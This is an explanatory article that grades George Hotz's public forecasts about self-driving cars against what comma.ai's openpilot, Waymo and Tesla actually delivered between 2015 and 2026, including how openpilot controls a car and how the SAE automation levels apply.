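# George Hotz's self-driving forecasts and what comma.ai shipped

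## Comma.ai, the levels of driving automation and how a forecast is graded

George Hotz, known online as geohot, is an American programmer and entrepreneur. At 17 he became the first person to unlock an iPhone from its carrier, according to Teslarati's *Comma AI founder George Hotz is stepping down from the company*, and he later clashed with Sony over hacking the PlayStation 3. In September 2015 he founded comma.ai, which sells a small windscreen device with cameras for cars its customers already own. The device runs openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which steers and controls the speed of supported cars while the driver supervises. The current model, the comma four, costs $999.

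Since 2015 Hotz has also made public forecasts about when comma.ai and larger companies, such as Tesla and the robotaxi operator Waymo, would get cars to drive themselves. These forecasts are hard to score because people have used "self-driving" for everything from a car that holds its lane on a motorway to a car with nobody in it.

### Hotz's roles at comma.ai

The job Hotz held when he made a forecast matters because a chief executive who promises a product by December can move staff and money to meet that deadline, which an outsider can't do.

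- September 2015: Hotz founds comma.ai and runs it as chief executive.
- September 2018: Hotz gives up that post and becomes head of research.
- March 2019: Hotz reportedly leaves, then returns in May 2019 as president.
- October 2022: Hotz withdraws from daily work.
- November 2025: Hotz reportedly leaves altogether.

Some of these entries are better supported than others. TechCrunch's *George Hotz, aka ‘geohot,’ is leaving Comma.ai for a lofty AI project*, published in November 2022 and based on an interview with Hotz, is the best account of the earlier ones. Four years earlier Hotz, the only member of comma.ai's board, had "fired himself as CEO" to build a research group for models that can drive cars. By 2022 the chief operating officer, Alex Matzner, and the chief technology officer, Harald Schäfer, were handling most of the day-to-day leadership, while Hotz stayed on as president and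 sole board member. The company had not had a chief executive since Riccardo Biasini left the post in 2019, though Teslarati still called Hotz the CEO in its report on his 2022 withdrawal. TechCrunch's article doesn't mention an absence in the spring of 2019, so the two dates given for it are less certain.

The 2025 departure is less well documented. *George Hotz*, a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article, says he left "entirely" that November, citing only his LinkedIn profile. A month after the reported departure, geohot (2025), in *Five years of tinygrad*, described his work on tinygrad, a machine-learning framework, and did not mention comma.ai. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a TechCrunch report from September 2026, mentions only the 2022 withdrawal. Hotz may well have given up the presidency in 2025, but a secondhand report of a LinkedIn entry is weak evidence.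 It also does not show whether he still owns part of the company.

### How the device controls a car

comma.ai adds surprisingly little to the car. Following the *comma four Setup Guide*, the customer pulls off the trim behind the rearview mirror and unplugs the cable of the camera that serves the factory lane-keeping system. A harness, which is a connector box with cables, goes between that camera and the car. The device goes on the windscreen, and one more cable joins it to the harness. comma.ai puts the whole job at 15 minutes and promises that removing the device leaves the car as it was.

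The harness connects the device to the car's internal network, the CAN bus, over which the car's computers exchange short messages. On most cars since 2016, some of those messages can turn the wheel, open the throttle or apply the brakes. Factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, already work this way. According to *opendbc*, the documentation for comma.ai's car-interface software, the harness connects to two CAN buses and splits one of them. The device can then send its own commands in place of the factory system's. comma.ai doesn't add motors to the wheel or pedals, so openpilot can't run on a car without its own electronic controls.

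Once the driver switches the system on, the cameras film the road, a neural network predicts the path the car should take, and software turns that path into commands. On the Honda Civic, one of the first two cars openpilot supported, the steering message sets a torque (a twisting force) rather than an angle, so openpilot keeps comparing the wheel's actual angle with the angle the path requires and correcting the torque. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese car-industry article, reports that on certain models openpilot only keeps the car centred in its lane, while the factory cruise control still handles following distance and braking.

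A power-steering motor can overpower a person, so the limits on these commands are important. comma.ai uses only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, and carmakers cap the torque that these messages can request. An interface board called the panda, which sits between openpilot and the car, applies further limits. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, maximum steering within the limits takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre American motorway lane has about 95 centimetres to spare on each side, so the worst steering error within the limits would take it to the lane line in a little under a second. An alert driver has a fair chance of correcting that in time, but a driver who is reading a phone probably doesn't.

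Handing back control is simpler. The panda stores a yes-or-no setting for whether openpilot may send control messages. Turning on cruise control sets it to yes. Cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to no, and the commands stop immediately. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a blog post from the time of an earlier device, comma.ai stressed that none of this depends on the neural network. A bad prediction can steer the car badly, but pressing the brake still cuts openpilot off. The design relies on the assumption, stated in the post, that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option."

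That is true only while somebody is watching the road. openpilot can stop sending commands at any moment because a person is there to take over, and a driver-facing camera checks for distraction. How well this works in practice is disputed. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after five crashes.

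### The levels of driving automation

The phrase "level 2" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with a scale from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 cover warnings, emergency interventions and continuous help with either steering or speed. The forecasts concern levels 2 to 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does | Where it works |
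|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Supervises at all times | Wherever the feature engages |
| 3 | Drives | May stop watching the road, but must take over when asked | Under set conditions |
| 4 | Drives, with no human backup | Rides as a passenger | Within a defined area or set of conditions |
| 5 | Drives, with no human backup | Rides as a passenger | Wherever a human could drive |

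The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2, the driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", in NHTSA's wording. From Level 3 upwards, the feature performs the complete driving task, and Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* tells the person in the driver's seat, "You are not driving". According to the website Causes, Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan was the first certified Level 3 system that a carmaker sold. Level 3 still needs a human ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 car must handle failures itself, usually by pulling over and stopping safely.

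Comma.ai could not reach Level 3 just by training a better neural network, because its safety design treats switching off as harmless. Switching off is unsafe when the driver has stopped watching the road, so a Level 3 system would have to keep driving until the driver was ready to take over.

*Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car might have a Level 3 feature for motorway jams and a Level 2 feature for other roads. The levels also don't measure how well a feature drives. A feature that needs the driver's help once a year is still Level 2 if the driver has to watch all year, while a shuttle that drives slowly around a single car park with nobody aboard can be Level 4. Software can improve for years without changing level, so a forecast of fewer disengagements (moments when the automation stops controlling the car, often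 because the driver takes over) is not a forecast of Level 4.

openpilot is a Level 2 system. comma.ai places it there in *Safety*, and the company's *Limitations* page denies that openpilot's lane centring can "automatically drive the vehicle".

Hotz has his own version of the levels, based on who is liable when the car crashes. In his version, the decisive step is when liability shifts from the driver to the company. Some of his forecasts use this version, so their grades can depend on whether the grader uses his definitions or the standard ones.

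The two versions give the same result for openpilot, since comma.ai supplies the software with "no warranty of fitness for any purpose" and leaves the driver in charge. They can give different results for other systems. If a carmaker offered to pay for every crash of a system that still needs a watchful driver, the system would pass Hotz's liability test but remain at SAE Level 2. If another company sold a car that drives itself around one city but made the owner contractually liable as far as the law allows, the car would be Level 4 under the SAE standard but fail Hotz's test.

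The liability test has some merit, because a company that pays for crashes has put money behind its claim, which is harder to fake than a label on a brochure. But the result also depends on the company's wealth and appetite for legal risk. A small company might refuse to cover a system that a large one would insure, so a refusal would be weak evidence of how well the system drives.

### Grading a forecast

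A forecast that anyone can grade names an event, a date and a criterion for deciding whether the event happened. Suppose a founder had announced in January 2020, "By the end of 2022 we will sell a car that drives itself." (This example and the others below are invented.) The date is clear. The event is a sale, so a prototype on a test track or a page that takes deposits would not be enough. But "drives itself" is ambiguous, because a headline writer might apply it to a Level 2 car, which would not meet SAE's definition of Level 3.

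Hotz's early product shows how loosely the term "self-driving" is used. The comma one was a $999 kit that he cancelled in October 2016. Reuters (2016) reported that California's motor-vehicle department had sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and that he replied that the kit was not a fully self-driving system because the driver had to monitor it constantly. Fortune (2017) described a car with Hotz's technology as "driving itself". Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong commercial incentive to confuse Level 2 with Level 4, and that drivers who overrate their car then fail to pay attention.

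The fairest way to grade a forecast is by the definition the speaker gave when making it. If Hotz defined a level by liability, his forecast is graded on liability, and the result under SAE's definition is also given if it differs. SAE's definition applies when he named a level without defining it. Definitions given only after the deadline do not count.

Dates take less judgment to grade. "Within three years" is counted from the day of the statement, and a range such as "four to six years" is graded at its later end. Something that arrives six months late is a miss, though a much smaller one than something that never arrives. It is still a miss if a regulator's letter or a lack of money stopped the product, because forecasting includes anticipating such obstacles.

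Many statements about the future can't be graded this way. "We want to put our kit in every new Honda" is an aim. A company that falls short of it has failed to deliver, but it hasn't made a false prediction. "We will ship by December" is harder to classify because it is both a plan and a prediction. It counts as a forecast because customers act on the date.

"Robotaxis are at least ten years away" is a lower bound, so it is wrong only if robotaxis arrive within ten years. Because it would still be correct if they arrived in thirty years or never, it deserves much credit only if well-informed people at the time expected them sooner.

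An undated claim, such as "One day nobody will need a driving licence," can come true but can't be proved wrong. A grader can only check whether events are moving in the predicted direction, and whether that is for the reason the speaker gave.

Hotz also had a commercial interest when he made many of his forecasts. The TechCrunch article on his withdrawal in 2022 also reported that comma.ai was "aggressively hiring" and wanted to sell 100,000 devices a year. The company had raised $10 million from individuals the year before, after an initial $8.1 million from the venture-capital firm a16z. Matzner used the occasion to announce major machine-learning updates for later that month. An optimistic date helps a company hire, raise money and sell products as soon as the founder announces it, while any harm from missing it comes years later, if people remember. Forecasts about rivals are subject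 to a different bias, because a company that sells driver assistance for existing cars gains when buyers believe that driverless cars are far off.

Forecasts that go against the company's interest, such as an admission that its own product will need a supervising driver for many years, deserve to be taken more seriously. A forecast that serves that interest can still be sincere, and it is graded the same way.

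## The dated promises of 2015 to 2017

### The Acura and the wagers with Elon Musk

In October 2015, a month after founding comma.ai, Hotz bought an Acura ILX and began making it drive itself. CleanTechnica's *Geohot Takes On Tesla Autopilot From His Garage* (2015) reported that the build took about a month. Hotz then took Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg Businessweek for a ride on the motorway, sitting behind the wheel with his hands off it. Jalopnik's *The First Guy To Hack An iPhone Built His Own Autonomous Car*, relying on Bloomberg's report, rated the Acura roughly level with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, released that October.

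The car carried about $20,000 of parts, most of which it didn't need for driving. These included a roof-mounted LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Hotz told The Truth About Cars (*George Hotz and Our Self-Driving Future*, 2015) that the LIDAR only gathered training data and that he turned it off when the system was engaged. That left one camera and the Acura's own radar, which he priced at "well under $1,000", although the camera alone cost about $575. Heavy rain was still a problem because he hadn't adapted the software to windscreen wipers. It was unclear what he was promising to build, because he said he wasn't targeting Level 3 at that point, while Electrek reported that he had founded comma.ai to develop Level 3 systems.

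Hotz wanted to beat Mobileye, the Israeli company whose vision chip Tesla then used in Autopilot. He had spent part of 2015 negotiating with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to replace it. In emails that Electrek quoted, Musk offered him a job with a multimillion-dollar bonus, payable when Tesla dropped Mobileye. Hotz declined and wrote, "I'll ping you when I crush Mobileye."

Tesla replied publicly on 16 December 2015 with *Correction to article* (2015), which called it "extremely unlikely" that one person, or even a small company without extensive validation capability, could produce an autonomous system fit for production cars. Tesla argued that getting a machine-learning system to be 99% correct is relatively easy, but that reaching the necessary 99.9999% is "vastly more difficult". That means cutting errors from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000. Tesla didn't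 specify what the percentages counted, but if a system made one decision a second, its errors would go from one every 100 seconds to one every 278 hours of driving.

That argument applies best to cars that drive unsupervised. A driver who is watching the road can catch many errors, so a company can sell a Level 2 product with a much higher error rate. comma.ai got driver assistance into thousands of production cars, but by December 2026 it had released nothing that drives without supervision. Tesla's prediction was wrong if driver assistance counts as an "autonomous driving system"; otherwise it has held so far.

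Musk made a similar point to Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*: "Demoware is easy; production software is hard." He said full autonomy was not "a one-guy-and-three-months problem", but thought Hotz could rival Mobileye if he raised money, hired people and spent a few years on testing and bug fixes. In Reason's August 2017 interview, *Super Hacker George Hotz*, Hotz said he had come to respect Musk's point about validation.

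In the same interview, Hotz said he had only ever claimed that he could build a better vision system than Mobileye's by himself in three months, and that he "kind of did that". He gave no measure of "better" and cited no test of the two systems, so this claim can't be graded. *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (Korosec, 2016) reported that the two companies parted ways in July 2016, only seven months after Musk had insisted that Tesla would keep using Mobileye's technology. The split reflects badly on Musk's assurance, but it isn't evidence for Hotz's system, which Tesla never adopted.

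According to Musk, Hotz proposed a bet that a car with his vision system could stay in its lane for the length of Interstate 405 in southern California. Musk declined because he suspected Hotz could make it work on one stretch of road but not everywhere. Hotz blamed the terms, telling CNNMoney (2016) that Musk wanted to be able to turn down the technology even if it met all the contract's requirements. In Reason's *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage*, the edited magazine version of the 2017 interview, he compared this to betting on a coin flip when the other side decides how the coin landed.

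In December 2015 Hotz had also said he would release a video "in a few months" of the Acura beating a Tesla Model S on Interstate 405. The video had not appeared by early April 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vs comma.ai*. By then comma.ai had issued a different challenge on Twitter, to build the first vehicle that could cross San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge without human intervention. Musk hadn't responded when the Guardian covered the challenge that month, in an article that the Deccan Herald republished. Asked about it in 2017, Hotz said both companies' cars could now cross the bridge without intervention and that "we both win". He gave no date for either car, though the challenge was to be first.

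### The $999 kit

Hotz named a price before he named a deadline. The December 2015 reports mention a product costing about $1,000 but no deadline. Lambert's *Comma.ai claims to have packaged the Tesla Autopilot* traces the end-of-2016 promise to that December, but it was written nine months later. Brown's *Comma.ai's $999 Add-On Brings Tesla Autopilot to Other Cars* traces the sub-$1,000 device to April 2016. The earliest report with the deadline seems to be Electrek's *Hacker Geohot secured VC funding for his self-driving car/AI startup*, from March 2016. On 4 April, CNNMoney reported the promise of a kit for less than $1,000 before the end of 2016, which would be about as hard to install as IKEA furniture is to assemble.

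Some of these reports call the date a goal, but Hotz kept repeating it to potential customers, so it counts as a forecast.

In late May 2016 comma.ai took the Acura to a track day for self-driving cars at Thunderhill, California. The Drive's *Can George Hotz “Win” Self-Driving Cars?* reported that others in the field who were asked about the year-end date all doubted it. The Acura's $50,000 GPS had failed. Driving at only 35 mph, the car put two wheels in the dirt on each of its first two attempts and then completed a lap. Hotz had been too pessimistic beforehand, saying that a fully autonomous lap was probably not going to happen.

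He unveiled the comma one in September 2016 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference in San Francisco. It cost $999 plus $24 a month for the software, or $1,287 over the first year. The box replaced the rearview mirror and worked only with certain Hondas and Acuras, although in March Hotz had hoped to support at least the five most popular cars in the US. According to Brown, he told the audience, "It is fully functional. It's about on par with Tesla Autopilot."

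He was more careful a week later in The Drive's *How George Hotz’s $999 Autonomous Driving Tech Actually Works*, where he said that at the beta stage the device "won't be quite what Autopilot is" and called it "a fancy cruise control". It would not change lanes, a feature of Autopilot that Hotz dismissed as "a parlor trick" because Tesla relied on short-range sensors that could miss a fast car coming up from behind. His safety argument was reasonable, but the two products still didn't do the same things. In 2016 the claim of parity rested mostly on Hotz's word, as Consumer Reports did not rank openpilot until 2020.

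Hotz had also scaled back his delivery promise. He now expected limited deliveries by the end of the year, and joked that the units would be "harder to come by than Kanye West's sneakers". The first would go to beta testers in the San Francisco Bay Area who owned a compatible car and had recorded enough driving with chffr, comma.ai's dash-cam app.

On 27 October NHTSA sent Hotz a letter and a special order, which is a formal demand for information. Tatarevic's *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* goes through the letter in detail. The agency wrote that it would "strongly encourage you to delay selling or deploying your product" until he could ensure it was safe. In the order, it asked how customers would install and use the device, on which roads and in what weather it was safe, what testing supported those answers, and what would happen if somebody plugged it into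 an unsupported car. Hotz had until 10 November to reply or face fines of up to $21,000 a day, and the agency warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective.

Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. In tweets, he complained that the regulators "open with threats" and said he would rather build technology than deal with them and their lawyers (Fortune, *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device*, 2016).

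How much of this NHTSA caused is debatable. The agency had asked for a delay and for answers to its questions. Tatarevic thought Hotz could have written the answers in a day, which seems optimistic for the questions about testing. He also thought the mirror replacement looked illegal. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argued that NHTSA wasn't trying to close the company, but that having to reply under oath must have helped scare Hotz off. In Hotz's defence, Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) pointed out that many parts of the letter would also apply to Tesla and other carmakers.

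On 30 November comma.ai released openpilot's code for free, along with plans for the Neo, a smartphone-based device that hobbyists could build themselves. Korosec (2016) reported in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that the software offered adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on certain Hondas and Acuras at release. comma.ai again claimed parity with Autopilot, this time with Autopilot "at launch", a lower bar than the version available at the time.

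The forecast failed as a promise to sell a kit, because comma.ai had not sold any by the deadline. It did much better as a prediction that the technology would exist by then, since anyone with the right car and some skill could build a working device a month before the deadline.

Hotz argued in 2017 that the second grade is the one that matters. He told Reason that he might have sold 1,000 units to enthusiasts at a profit of about $400 each, but that a lawsuit would have cost more than the $400,000 he made. He said that publishing the plans avoided the lawsuit and would "still basically achieve the same outcome", and that people could build the device for "way less than $1,000".

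This may be roughly true for comma.ai, which wanted driving data more than hardware revenue, but not for customers, who had expected a finished product and got a parts list and a repository of code. The number of users also fell well short of the 1,000 buyers Hotz had imagined. Nine months after the release, he counted 99 people running openpilot in the interview with Reason and 73 in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017).

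### The seven-step plan

Around the summer of 2017, comma.ai published a seven-step plan to "win self driving cars". In it, the company counted over a million miles of driving data and treated the panda interface board as finished. This fits Zaleski's August report of the same mileage and a panda that had recently gone on sale for $88.

| Step | Status in the plan | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
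| 1. Collect data and train a driving model | Done | Done |
| 2. Control existing cars electronically | Done | Done |
| 3. "Own the network" of users and drive down disengagements | Under way | Many more users, but the step has no finishing line |
| 4. Show statistically that openpilot is safer than a human on certain stretches of road | To come | No public demonstration |
| 5. Get an insurance company to underwrite a policy | To come | Not reached |
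| 6. Ship a Level 3 system | To come | Not reached |
| 7. Add roads until the system is Level 4 or 5 | To come | Not reached |

Comma.ai has clearly completed only the two steps it had already marked as done in 2017. The plan set no dates for the other steps, so they can't strictly be called late. Its only dated goal was to move from the third-largest network of cars to the second-largest by the end of the year.

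Much of the plan depends on step 4. comma.ai planned to record every mistake openpilot made and compare that record with one of human drivers' mistakes, collected through chffr. It reasoned that insurers already cover human drivers, so they would surely cover a system with a better record. This reasoning from step 4 to step 5 is sound but limited.

Step 4 is much harder than the plan suggests, partly because serious crashes are rare. Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, over roughly three trillion miles, or about one death per 75 million miles. A system would have to drive about 225 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was lower. comma.ai had a little over one million miles, and those included ordinary human driving recorded with chffr. Minor crashes are more common, so an insurer might accept less evidence, but it would still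 want many more miles than comma.ai had.

The crash record for the miles driven also reflects the software and the driver together, because everyone who uses openpilot is supposed to be supervising it. To estimate how the software would do alone, comma.ai would have to review the disengagements and judge which would have ended in a crash.

Step 6 is ambiguous because the plan described its Level 3 product as a car "you can sleep in", but a Level 3 driver still has to take over when asked. Hotz told Reason that the driver would have 15 seconds to do so, which is a short time for someone who was asleep. A car whose passengers can safely sleep is Level 4. openpilot has reached neither level, so the grade is the same whichever one the plan meant.

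### What Hotz told Reason in August 2017

Justin Monticello's interview for Reason supplied the dates that the plan lacked. It contains several forecasts, and later retellings can easily run them together.

The first promise to fall due was Hotz's forecast of openpilot's user growth. He said 99 people were running it and expected "10x growth in the next year", to 1,000. comma.ai later reported thousands of daily users, so openpilot did grow that much, but without a count from August 2018, it is unclear whether it did so by then.

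Hotz set a target for the end of 2018: "In 2018, I want to support the majority of the top 20 cars". That meant at least eleven models, which was demanding because openpilot supported only Hondas and Acuras at the time of the interview, with Toyotas planned for later that year. In the magazine version, Hotz said the three best sellers were pickup trucks and six of the next seven were Hondas and Toyotas. Even with all six, comma.ai would have needed five more models, either pickups or cars further down the list. A list of supported cars from December 2018 would show whether the company met the target.

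Near the end of the interview, Monticello asked when openpilot would reach Level 3, which would let drivers stop paying attention on certain roads. Hotz described much the same route as in the seven-step plan, starting with better hardware and a long period of supervised use, and guessed "in some stretches of road, maybe two years". That would have been August 2019, and openpilot is still Level 2 more than seven years after that date.

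Hotz's most cautious statement was about solving self-driving completely. comma.ai had been working on it for about two years, and he thought it would take "at least another three in order to fully solve the problem". No company had a full solution by August 2020, so this lower bound was correct. He deserves some credit, because in December 2015 Musk had expected complete autonomy within about two years. But Hotz gave only a minimum, so his statement should not be graded as a forecast that self-driving would arrive in 2020.

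Hotz made his boldest forecast in August 2017: "Most self-driving cars in the world, in five years, will be Comma.ai." He was comparing comma.ai to Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones while Apple holds the expensive end of the market. By August 2022, the forecast was wrong under any definition of "self-driving". If the term requires Level 3 or higher, comma.ai had no such cars, because openpilot still needed a supervising driver. If Level 2 counts, Tesla was far ahead. The Drive reported in 2016 that more than 100,000 Tesla users were contributing driving data, and in late 2022 comma.ai was still hoping to reach sales of 100,000 devices a year.

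Readers could also conclude that Hotz promised Level 4 by 2022, largely because of the magazine's introduction. It says Hotz "insists that within five years" comma.ai will push out new software and "boom, all these cars are level-four self-driving". Neither the transcript nor the magazine's own version of his answer gives a date for that update. Hotz was arguing that if comma.ai solved self-driving a year after Google, it could upgrade its customers' cars overnight while Google was still working out how to sell an expensive vehicle.

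The five-year figure comes from elsewhere in the conversation. Right after the forecast about most of the world's self-driving cars, Monticello asked whether Hotz wanted every viewer to have the means of making their own car self-driving within five years. Hotz answered, "Yeah." The question was about what he wanted and didn't specify a level of automation.

A later exchange comes closer to the magazine's summary. Monticello suggested that he would come back in five years and not have to drive himself. "Yeah, probably. Probably," Hotz said, adding a moment later, "Hey, I might be wrong." It is fair to treat this as a hedged forecast of a car that needs no driver by August 2022. comma.ai missed it, even under Hotz's own definition, in which "level four means the human is never liable", because an openpilot driver in 2022 was still responsible for the car.

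## Forecasts about Waymo, Tesla and the industry since 2017

When Hotz made his 2017 forecasts about comma.ai, he also predicted how its larger rivals would do. That August, he told Reason that Google, whose self-driving project had by then become Waymo, was "going to get to level four before we will". He thought Google would still lose, because it would get there "with a $100,000 system" and then have to work out how to get it into people's hands. He expected Tesla to end up like Apple, with the "high-end 20–25 percent of the market".

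### Waymo's size and costs

Hotz was right that Google would be first. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, more than five years before Tesla did the same in Austin. He deserves only modest credit, since he added "Nobody doubts this" when he made the forecast.

Waymo has not lost, though. Semafor reported in October 2026 that the company had roughly 4,000 cars and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year (relayed in Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its service covered 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless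 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulatory data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Hotz wrongly assumed that Google would have to sell cars. A taxi company can spread the price of a car over thousands of fares. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, lists Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. At 51,000 rides a day, about 2,100 cars would average roughly 24 rides each. A car that kept up that pace for five years would give about 44,000 rides, so a $100,000 system would cost a little over $2 a ride.

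Reliable figures for the cost of a Waymo car are hard to find. Hotz later put it at about $500,000, according to TubeGraph's automated summary of his appearance on the Jim Rutt Show in 2023 or later. This is a rival's estimate, reported secondhand. If it were right, the same calculation would put the car's cost at about $11 a ride, which is a lot to recover from a city taxi fare.

These sums also leave out charging, cleaning, insurance and remote staff, and Hubbard reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026 to keep expanding. It may still be a bad business, but it found a way to offer an expensive system to the public.

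In mid-2019, Hotz gave a different reason why being first wouldn't pay, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *George Hotz: Comma.ai, OpenPilot, and Autonomous Vehicles*. He argued that Uber is hard to displace because a competitor has to attract drivers and riders at the same time, whereas anyone with enough capital can fill a city with self-driving cars, as many companies did with electric scooters. He thought that Waymo was about three years ahead and that General Motors had limited Google to a monopoly of "at most three years" by buying the robotaxi company Cruise.

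Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but California suspended its permits in October 2023 and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Six years after opening near Phoenix, Waymo still has no American rival of comparable size. Hotz's scooter argument could still prove right if the technology becomes cheap and widely available, but Waymo's lead has lasted about twice as long as he said it would. He correctly doubted that Cruise would overtake Waymo, saying that would "really surprise" him.

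### "It's a scam" and "No one's close"

The Verge put "scam" in the headline of a July 2018 profile of Hotz. He used the word again in January 2020, when Reason interviewed him at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas for *George Hotz: Fully Self-Driving Cars Are a 'Scam'*. Waymo, Cruise and a smaller company, Zoox, were promising that fleets of driverless taxis would arrive soon. Hotz said "It's a scam" and "No one's close," and dismissed cars without a human safety monitor as a "press demo".

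"No one's close" was wrong about Waymo at Level 4. By late 2019 the company had started driverless trips for a small group of test riders near Phoenix, and it opened the service to the public nine months after the interview. The remark was fairer to the rest of the industry, which had missed most of its target dates. It is still true of Level 5, which nobody has reached. "Scam" is an accusation of dishonesty rather than a forecast, and Waymo's later growth makes it look unfair to Waymo, at least.

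Hotz had been more accurate half a year earlier, in mid-2019, when he told Fridman that Waymo could be driving without a safety driver in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, "by like 2020, 2021". He limited this to Level 4 on well-defined, fairly empty streets and ruled out "level five, New York City". This is probably the best of his forecasts about rivals that included a date, because he got the company, place and period right.

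In the same conversation he called what Waymo and Cruise were doing "impossible" because of how their software divided the work. One part recognised what was around the car and passed a description to another part, which planned the route. Hotz thought engineers could never write a complete specification for that description. A human driver who sees a bush knows a car may be coming from behind it, but a list of visible objects and drivable areas leaves that out. Engineers could add hidden areas to the list, but Hotz said he would then come up with ten more examples.

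The two statements are compatible if he meant that the approach could work on simple streets but never everywhere. Waymo has since gone well beyond simple streets, and its largest fleet is in and around San Francisco. This doesn't quite refute him, because Waymo has changed its software since 2019 and still operates only within defined areas.

Hotz also offered to bet "even money" against the companies promising Level 5 vehicles for 2020, 2021 or 2022. He would have won that bet, but he could have lost a bet against driverless fleets of any kind because of Waymo's Phoenix service.

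Hotz withdrew his earlier dates in the January 2020 interview. Reason summarised his 2017 position as long stretches of driving without human attention by 2020 and full self-driving in limited areas by 2022. "None of that's true," Hotz replied. The second prediction came true for the industry less than a year later, when Waymo began offering full self-driving in a limited area near Phoenix in October 2020.

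He replaced it with "Profitable robo-taxis are still a decade away", which points to January 2030. The forecast is still open, and Waymo's growth doesn't settle it, because a company can sell millions of rides at a loss.

By his second Fridman interview in late 2020, *George Hotz: Hacking the Simulation & Learning to Drive with Neural Nets*, Hotz objected mainly to Waymo's product. He supposed that a Waymo was 20% slower than an Uber. He said a cheaper, slower taxi would struggle because UberPool already let riders accept a slower trip for a lower fare, and only about 15% of rides were shared. He did "not think level four autonomous cars are viable" and rejected the idea that Waymo would eventually surpass comma.ai.

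The number of rides in California is strong evidence against Hotz's view of demand. The UberPool comparison was already weak, because a shared ride also means sitting with strangers, while a Waymo passenger has the car to themselves. Waymo has surpassed comma.ai in what its cars can do without a human, but Hotz was talking partly about business, and comma.ai was already profitable in 2020.

The 2021 interview with the investor Dave Lee adds little that can be graded. The show notes for *George Hotz: Self-Driving Cars & the Future of AI* list a segment called "Only 3: Tesla, Comma.ai, Mobileye". The segment title suggests that Hotz left Waymo out of the serious contenders, but it gives no date and doesn't specify what the three were competing for.

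### Tesla and the gap of one to two years

Hotz has been much more positive about Tesla. "Tesla's gonna win level five," he told Fridman in 2019, adding that comma.ai would be "one to two years behind". He refused to give a date for Tesla. CleanTechnica's *George Hotz: "Tesla's Going To Win Level 5"* (2020) confirms the wording. He thought Tesla's approach of collecting data from ordinary customers was "the only strategy that works". That was wrong for Level 4, which Waymo reached first with a different strategy.

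His narrower forecasts about Tesla did well:

- In 2019 he offered to bet against Tesla having a robotaxi fleet by the end of that year. It had none.
- In 2020 he was willing to bet $10,000 that Tesla would introduce camera-based driver monitoring before Level 5. Tesla began using its cabin camera for this in 2021. The bet was less daring than it sounds, as there were already reports that Tesla was testing the feature.
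- Also in 2020, he predicted that Tesla would "come around to my way" and adopt end-to-end driving, in which one neural network goes from camera images to a planned path. By early 2024 Tesla was promoting version 12 of its software as using "nothing but neural nets", a phrase quoted by Torque News. Hotz gave no date, but events moved in the direction he predicted.

Tesla now runs cars without a human supervisor, though on a far smaller scale than Waymo. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla started a pilot in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. Musk had planned for 500 cars by the end of 2025. In early June 2026, about 20 were running unsupervised, all in Austin. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis, compared with 577 from Waymo.

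The service then grew quickly. In July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", though Tesla itself decided which incidents counted as notable (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced it had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

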